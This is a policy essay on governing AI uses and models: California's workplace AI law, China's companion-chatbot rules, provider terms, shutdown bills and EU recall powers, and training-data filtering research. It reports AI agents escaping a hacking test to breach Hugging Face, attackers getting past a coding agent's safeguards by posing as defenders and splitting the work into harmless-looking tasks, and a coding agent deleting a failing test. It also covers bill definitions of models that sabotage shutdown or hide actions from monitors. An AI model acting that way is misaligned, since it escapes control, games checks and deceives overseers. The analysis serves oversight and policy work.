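California has a narrower rule on the same problem, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. An employer that cannot corroborate the result may not use it.

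The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

The corroboration rule will probably matter more than the ban on relying solely on AI. A manager who approves 60 dismissals in an hour has taken part in each of them, so the employer can deny that the software decided alone. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI's suggestions may eventually rubber-stamp them. Under the corroboration rule, a court can ask what else the manager looked at. But the statute does not define "primarily", and employers will be tempted to describe the score as one factor among many and skip both the check and the notice.

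The law covers scores from software much simpler than a language model, including attendance and productivity trackers. It does not cover hiring, so the supermarket chain could let a model reject cashiers' applications without breaking SB 947, though it could not let the model dismiss cashiers it already employs. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

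Newsom signed a similar rule for medicine, AB 1979. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The rule also does not cover patients at home, who have no professional to consult.

### Companion services in China

China has put stricter limits on casual chat. Its Interim Measures on human-like interactive services, which five government bodies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistant, education and research tools are exempt unless they provide such interaction. The rules can therefore apply to a model in one app but not in another.

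The law firm guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) goes through the Measures article by article. Much of the content the Measures prohibit is political or familiar from Chinese internet law, including subversion, separatism, pornography and rumours. Providers must also prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, verbally abuses users, or extracts secrets and private information from them.

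China's more unusual prohibitions concern the user's relationship with the service. Providers may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real-life relationships, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The European rule on manipulation applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely, while China treats emotional dependence as a danger in itself, for adults as well as children.

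| Users | What providers must do |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Make clear that the service is AI; let users leave easily; step in and call a guardian or emergency contact if a life is in danger |
| Minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; provide a restricted mode with time limits; let parents block characters and limit spending |
| Children under 14 | Obtain a guardian's consent for any other human-like service |
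| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use and display warnings prominently |

Providers must also remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Just Security reads this as applying to all users, while Latham & Watkins reads it as applying to users who show signs of dependence.

Before launching a service, a provider must assess its safety and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do both again after major technical changes and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing an app. According to Just Security, the assessment covers how long people spend on the service but has no separate category for emotional dependence, the risk that most distinguishes these rules from others.

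The largest companies responded by removing features from their general assistants, which stayed online. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, had let people create characters with a fixed personality and manner of speaking. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) reports that both companies announced in early July that they would end this by the 15th. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao.

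The Measures did not require the companies to close the features for adults. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty, because officials had not yet published detailed standards. The maximum fine under the Measures, 200,000 yuan or about $30,000, is small for either company. But the authorities can also suspend a service, which is a much greater risk for a company with hundreds of millions of users than losing one feature.

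Some users were distraught. NDTV's *Like My Lover* quotes one who had spent more than two years with an AI companion and called him "like my family, like my lover". Doubao let people view and export their characters' data until mid-October. A rule meant to protect people from emotional dependence led companies to cut off dependent users with about ten days' notice. A longer transition could have made the loss easier.

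It is also unclear how much dependence the closures prevented. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, stated only that the app "may" require age verification. People in China generally register with a phone or identity number, but minors can use an adult's. When turned on, Maoxiang's mode for minors limits users to four characters, three of them tutors and one a homework helper.

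A general assistant with no built-in character can also become a companion if someone confides in it every night. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, criticises the Measures for unclear concepts and for not settling which companies they regulate. It proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and recommends considering users' mental condition as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection.

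American states have concentrated on children and suicide. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users known to be minors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed another law that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before launch, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. This requirement is closer to the Chinese approach.

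### Rules that providers impose

Providers often restrict uses by contract before any law does. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review, or to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. These terms already cover the supermarket chain, two years before the European duties begin. But the provider decides whether to enforce them, and it loses a paying customer each time it does. An applicant whom the model rejected unfairly is not a party to the contract, so usually cannot enforce it.

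Some contracts restrict who can be a customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. It did this to stop such firms from using foreign subsidiaries to get round its regional restrictions.

*Identity checks* can enforce such restrictions. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government ID before using certain models, and in February 2026 it introduced a scheme that gives verified users more freedom in security work. Ordinary ChatGPT users get a lighter check, in which software estimates their age. According to Just Security, users who are probably under 18 may get a version that limits romantic role play and graphic content.

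An identity check can establish who opened an account, but not what that person intends or who else will use it. It is most useful when access depends on who the user is, as with a child or a licensed pharmacist. It is less useful against a criminal with a stolen passport or a security researcher who turns to crime, though it still makes opening a new account harder for a suspended user.

These checks also create risks for honest users. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 people, collected to settle disputes about users' ages. Someone asking a chatbot about an abusive husband or an employer who breaks the law has good reasons to stay anonymous. Providers can limit this harm by checking identity only for dangerous functions, such as advanced hacking tools.

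If a user breaks the rules, the provider can warn the user, switch off a function or suspend the account. Suspension is quick and does not require a court order, which helps when a user is in the middle of an attack. It can also be unfair. A toxicologist may ask the same questions as a poisoner, and a small company that loses access to a model may be unable to keep its product running. A provider that suspends accounts automatically therefore needs a person to hear appeals.

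### What the misuse figures show

Providers publish some of the misuse they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. The group had told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security firm, and had divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

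These reports prove that serious misuse happens and that providers catch some of it. They cannot show how common it is, because the number of cases a provider finds depends on both the amount of misuse and the share it detects. If a provider finds 100 cases one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, stayed the same while detection improved from 10 to 20 per cent, or halved while detection improved from 10 to 40 per cent.

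Counts of suspended accounts also don't measure how many people lost access, because one spammer may open 500 accounts and a company with 500 employees may share one. A suspended user may return under another name or move to a competitor, and the first provider will still record a success. The counts leave out the use of open-weight models that people run themselves. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can seldom check them against the original records.

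More useful figures would include the number of people involved, the share of suspensions reversed on appeal, and how often the provider catches outside testers who deliberately break the rules. If the provider caught 60 of 200 attempts, for instance, that would give a rough measure of how much similar misuse it misses.

### Uses or models?

Wang and colleagues argue that rules for models are shallow, and they also have a legal reason for preferring rules about uses. Courts generally hold companies liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone, and the same reasoning could protect many developers of general-purpose models.

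Companies can also redesign a technology to avoid rules that single it out. Wang and colleagues give the example of European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations to obtain similar commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky. A rule about a crop's effects on health would have covered both methods. Similarly, a ban on discriminatory hiring applies to an employer whether it uses a frontier model or a spreadsheet.

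Some rules can also apply outside the software. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license the laboratories that handle them, regardless of which AI model gave the advice.

The usual objection to restricting uses is that it requires somebody who controls the use and understands its risks. Reed and colleagues find that often nobody in the supply chain understands all the risks. Suppliers keep information about risks confidential or do not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when different companies' components interact. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a trip, and that agent might enlist another company's agent, which sends the user's passport to a fraudster. The user chose an innocent goal, and each component may have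 passed its own tests. In its Mills Review of 2026, Britain's financial regulator also warned that officials may be unable to identify who is responsible for decisions made through AI.

This shows that several companies should have duties, not that the law should regulate models. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible and extend some duties to its suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act takes a similar approach to recruitment tools. The case of a patient who gets bad advice at home is harder because there is no deployer, but a company still runs the chat service. China's Measures show that a rule about a use can bind that company directly.

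The reply is strongest when there is no service and no customer, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. The first condition is clearly met when there is no deployer, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

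The law could in principle punish people who deliberately misuse a model while hiding their identity, but the police may never identify them, or may find them in a country that will not extradite them. The provider can at least see the account and close it, which is a good reason to require providers to watch for dangerous misuse too. That requirement can work only while the provider runs the model on its own machines.

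## Slowing or shutting down a system in service

When a fault affects everyone who uses a model, the provider has to restrict or stop the service itself, because closing one account won't fix the problem. An update might make a company's agents leak passwords, for example. The provider can take several steps short of a full shutdown, and a government with the right legal power can order any of them.

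### From full service to shutdown

| Step | What the provider must have ready | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a function, such as web browsing | A separate switch for each function | Most work continues, but jobs that need the function fail |
| Suspend users | Logs that link activity to accounts, and staff to hear appeals | Suspended users lose the whole service; others notice nothing |
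| Reduce capacity | Limits for each customer, and a list of who gets priority | Queues and delays |
| Stop the model | A current list of everywhere it runs, a stop command the model cannot reach, and a replacement | Products built on the model fail unless the replacement takes over |
| Withdraw it from the market | Agreements with resellers, and a plan for refunds and exporting data | Customers have to move permanently |

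Reducing capacity mostly gives staff more time. If an agent runs at a tenth of its normal speed, they have ten times as long to notice what it is doing, but each of its actions is as dangerous as before.

To stop a model, the provider has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI did not know this for the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. Commercial models run in even more places, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to them.

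Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage, for example if it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another. A good shutdown procedure lets the agent finish the current step, or undoes it. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a way of being stopped that leaves them in a safe state. But if the agent is attacking someone, the provider should cut its connections immediately and deal with the unfinished work afterwards.

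When a model is slowed or shut down, customers can usually switch to an older model from the same provider or to a competitor's model. The older model is easier to switch to, but it doesn't help if all the provider's models are unavailable. Competitors may not have enough computing capacity for the extra customers. If a provider that handles 40 per cent of all requests stops, and its customers spread evenly among the others, demand on those providers rises by two-thirds. A hospital that cannot wait in a queue needs reserved capacity with a second provider, and should test the switch regularly, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

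### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law requires a developer to be able to do any of this. H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would impose such a requirement on the largest services. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

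The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through a hosted service, if they and their affiliates together earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year.

That last figure refers to the system's revenue, although some reports apply it to the whole company. The text counts gross revenue "from such technology", so a phone maker with sales of $300 billion would not be covered if its AI system earned only $100 million.

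The bill is less clear about new models. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model released in June 2026 would have had no revenue in 2025, so the bill would not cover it until January 2027 at the earliest. Its provider and the government would know least about it during those months. If the phrase means a product such as ChatGPT, whichever model currently powers it, that delay mostly disappears. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the first update could settle which meaning applies.

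The computing test is close to the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 9 × 10^25 operations at half the chip's peak speed. If the price halves, the same money buys twice as many operations, so the test's threshold rises automatically as hardware gets cheaper, but not as algorithms improve.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, including slowing the service, disabling functions, and switching to a backup or an earlier version.

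The bill defines a *covered incident* as any of these events, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
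- *loss of control*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the general wording sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to either report every such case or decide for themselves which ones Congress meant to cover.

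They would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, while New York's limit will be 72 hours. Fifteen days is slow for a law about emergencies, since the Secretary can hardly order a shutdown in response to an incident before knowing about it.

After a covered incident, the Secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check this, by inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets no end date for orders.

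A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A breach doesn't count if it results from a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a faulty report, but a company whose off switch didn't work when it received an emergency order could argue that it had 30 days to repair it. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

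### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and attacked another company, but the bill's text makes this doubtful.

OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could decide either way.

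The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the prototype that did most of the damage. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some customers probably had that model by July, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the model was too new to have earned anything in 2025, so the revenue test would exclude it unless officials counted ChatGPT as a whole.

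An order would have come too late in any case, because Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The duty to keep a working off switch might have been more useful, because OpenAI had trouble finding every version of the prototype, but it too applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Congress could close most of the gap with two amendments, one applying the duty to internal use and the other limiting the exclusion for testing to events that stay inside the test environment.

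### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the other pending House bill, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary's orders could cover development and internal use, so they could have applied to OpenAI's prototype if its training used more than 10^26 operations. According to the bill's text, an order could also apply to only some uses of a model, such as those by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain means of access.

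| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reach | Systems offered to others | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Duration | No stated limit | 45 days provisional, 90 days final, renewable |
| Challenge | Petition to the same Secretary, then appeals court | Administrative hearing, then district and appeals courts |
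| Maximum civil fine for defiance | $20M a day | $10M per violation per day |

The two bills share a purpose, but their triggers differ. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government stop a model that had concealed something from its monitors, even if it had hurt nobody, but not one that was about to help a terrorist release a virus. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the second model but not the first, because that bill requires a present or impending danger on a catastrophic scale. The Hugging Face breach might not have reached that scale.

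The Office of Rep. Trahan describes two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to correct the problem, but can skip the warning if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. In succession, the two orders could keep a model out of service for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding.

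Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the request was pending, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

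Suppose a company defies an order for 45 days. The maximum civil penalties are:

AI Kill Switch Act: 45 × $20 million = $900 million

FRONTIER Act: 45 × $10 million = $450 million

The second figure assumes a single continuing violation, so a developer that ignored separate restrictions on internal use and on sales might owe twice as much.

The maximum daily fine under either bill would be ruinous for a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. It would be less than the daily revenue of a system that earns $10 billion a year, which is about $27 million. The FRONTIER Act adds criminal penalties for wilful violations. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could order the company to comply.

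The FRONTIER Act had been referred to two House committees by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed changing how the bill treats state laws, but had not published new text by the end of the month.

### Withdrawal and recall in Europe, and a vetoed clause in California

The European Union already has powers of this kind under its AI Act, which distinguishes *withdrawal*, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, from *recall*, which takes it back from existing customers or disables it. A provider can recall a model on its own servers by doing little more than switching it off, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

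Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can enforce these measures with fines. It can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. Article 79 lets the supervising authority order an AI system that poses a risk to be corrected, withdrawn or recalled within 15 working days at most.

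These powers do not require a death toll or an earlier accident, so they are broader than those in either American bill. But Article 93 has no separate procedure for emergencies, and an evaluation followed by a discussion with the provider could take months.

California almost adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training any model that would use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown would have covered training runs, the model itself, and modified versions in the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. Developers would have had to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

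SB 1047 would not have given any official an emergency power like those in the federal bills, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Its advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act was that it would have applied earlier, requiring a developer to have a working off switch during training and testing, whether or not it ever sold the model. The law that California passed a year after the veto does not include this requirement.

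### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States government took a frontier model out of service without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both versions away from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

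Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. An order aimed at some users can have this result whenever the provider cannot distinguish them from the rest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to older ones.

The order was an *is-informed letter*, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

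Both stretched existing rules. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a separate bill to let it regulate such remote access, which suggests that existing law did not give it that power. No one had previously used the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

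The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the code-writing task to eight other models, including a Chinese one, and all of them could do it. This is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, although it comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion.

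On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American companies and agencies. Bove (2026) puts their number at more than 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. The export regulations required none of these promises.

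### Misuse, error and disruption

The June action shows how officials could misuse a shutdown power. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the government was targeting the company again. There is no proof of this, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment. Even a brief shutdown gives officials leverage over a company, particularly one preparing to go public, as Anthropic was.

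The FRONTIER Act protects better against misuse. Officials would have to put their reasons and conditions in writing, defend them at a hearing, and send every order to Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress, but its open-ended orders would put more pressure on a company to give in than the FRONTIER Act's orders, which expire after 45 days. The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid that procedure by calling their concern an export matter, so Congress should specify when export law can block access to a model inside the United States.

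Honest officials will also order unjustified shutdowns, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose they investigate 50 alarms a year, of which one is real. They recognise a real emergency 90 per cent of the time and mistake a harmless alarm for one 5 per cent of the time. On average they will order 0.9 justified shutdowns a year and about 2.5 unjustified ones, so nearly three-quarters of their orders will be wrong.

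When the evidence is uncertain, officials should issue a quick, narrow order and carry out a full review soon afterwards. In June, for instance, the government could have asked Anthropic to block requests to find software flaws while experts tested the other models. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, criminals could have done a great deal of harm while officials waited for certainty. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a clear statutory process based on technical facts.

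Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole idea in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to solve a hacking incident immediately, and the July breach supports this view. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. Any minimum standard carries that risk, but OpenAI's failure to find all its running prototypes suggests that competition had not produced a reliable off switch either. His objections are stronger against the government's power to give orders than against companies' duty to have an off switch.

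Essential services need particular care. If an ambulance service uses a model to sort emergency calls, a shutdown could kill people who were in no danger from the model. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order, which has to be proportionate only to the incident. A better text would require officials to also weigh the harm of stopping the model. It would exempt services that have no substitute for the model until they can switch to one, unless those services are themselves in danger.

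Providers could prepare for a shutdown by keeping a list of customers whose work affects people's safety and practising the switch to a backup with them. They would also have to protect the off switch, because a criminal or foreign government that gained control of it could simultaneously cut off every hospital and ambulance service that uses the model. The shutdown command should therefore require approval from at least two people and be sent over a network that neither customers nor the model can reach.

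## Enforcing rules on copies and modified models

An order to stop a model reaches only the copies that somebody is able and willing to stop. Critics of restrictions on general-purpose AI build a broader objection on this:

1. A rule binds only the people who control the system.
2. After release, control may pass to many people whom the authorities cannot identify.
3. The rule then no longer binds.

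This reasoning is sound for duties that continue after release, such as watching for misuse, when control does pass. But a developer completes some duties before release, such as cleaning the training data, which affects every copy. Control also passes completely only when the developer publishes the weights.

| What a rule might require | Model on the provider's computers | Copies licensed to known customers | Open weights |
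|---|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous data out of training | Developer does it before release | Developer does it before release | Developer does it before release |
| Filter requests and answers | Provider runs the filter | Customer runs it under a contract | Each user decides |
| Suspend a user | Provider can do it at once | Customer has to do it | Only a company hosting the model can do it |
| Repair a flaw | Everyone gets the repair | Each customer has to install it | Old copies stay in use |
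| Withdraw the model | Provider switches it off | Provider recalls it from a list of customers | Nobody can |

### Models on the provider's computers

Customers of the leading closed models send requests over the internet and never hold the weights, so it is clear which company the law can bind.

Ansari lists twenty mechanisms that a regulator could require at this stage, including identifying account holders, limiting how many requests they can send, filtering answers, restricting an agent's tools and cutting off a running deployment. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari also judged how well the mechanisms would work against twelve kinds of opponent, which differ in skill and in whether they develop, run, use or modify the model. Filtering answers was adequate against two of them, partly adequate against five and inadequate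 against five. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of the ratings for technical readiness and agreed with five.

Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. An investigative report by two House committee chairmen alleges that some Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such answers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The new model does not come with the filters that ran alongside the original, and its developer may publish its weights.

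In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill against this practice, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would direct the government to identify the Chinese and Russian organisations responsible and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect the copying. Sanctions may deter a company that wants to trade with the United States, but they cannot remove the capabilities a model has already gained through copying.

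### Copies licensed to customers

Some organisations, such as a hospital with confidential records, may want to run a model on their own machines. A developer can give them the weights under a contract. These customers then control the model, but the developer knows their names and addresses. A law could require the developer to keep a register of these customers, and require the customers to keep the model's filters running, install fixes and delete the model on request.

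The developer cannot easily see whether customers comply. A contract could require the customer to run the model, with the filters in place, only inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. Ansari expects this kind of proof to become practical for running models within two or three years. Google already sells cloud machines with the necessary technology, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offers it through its ordinary model service. Ansari attributes the delay to commercial decisions, since the technology exists.

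Licensing also becomes riskier as the number of customers grows. If each of 50 customers has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one copy escapes in a year is about 40 per cent. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA leaked to the public from copies given to approved researchers. Licensing is therefore a reasonable way to control models whose escape would do minor harm, but not those whose escape would be disastrous.

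### Open weights and the kill switch bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, told CNBC on 6 August 2026 that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem", according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. He said that once a company puts a model on the internet, people take it and change whatever they want, so there is little point in working with the company to fix it. He did not rule out including open models in an "alert system" later.

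The bill covers hosted services, so a company that earned enough by hosting an open-weight model might still have to be able to shut it down. But the company could shut down only the copies on its own machines.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a developer's loss of control over an open-weight model as permanent. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards in existing copies, choose who has access or withdraw the model. Further training can also remove the model's safeguards.

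### Can safeguards survive further training?

The most promising defence is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and removed the relevant documents from some models' training data.

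Their filter worked in two stages. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of sensitive biological vocabulary, which were about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all of these. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and kept nearly half of them, because a text can mention pathogens for harmless reasons. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

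To measure the result, the researchers used an existing four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, leaving 868. They also prepared a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

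The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for all 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps at most. One of these, *circuit breaking*, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A safeguard that fails after harmless fine-tuning is of little use in an open model, because adapting the model is one of the main reasons to download it.

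The likely explanation is that training a finished model to withhold something mostly hides the knowledge, whereas a filtered model has little to recover. This also limits what filtering can do:

- **Supplied information.** The filtered models could answer questions when the researchers gave them a text containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied texts together. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the text may not need the model, though a more capable model could also help them apply it.
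- **Behaviour.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as producing abuse. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.
- **Scale.** By the 6ND formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, more than 400 times less than the European Union's line for systemic risk. The models had no training as chatbots or agents.
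- **Persistence.** An attacker who can manage 10,000 steps can probably manage more. Good material may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the test's creators spent over $200,000 on their documents and questions, but nobody has measured how much this would slow an attacker down.

Filtering training data would probably help less against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can remove most virology from the data and still sell a good office assistant, but a model learns much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming.

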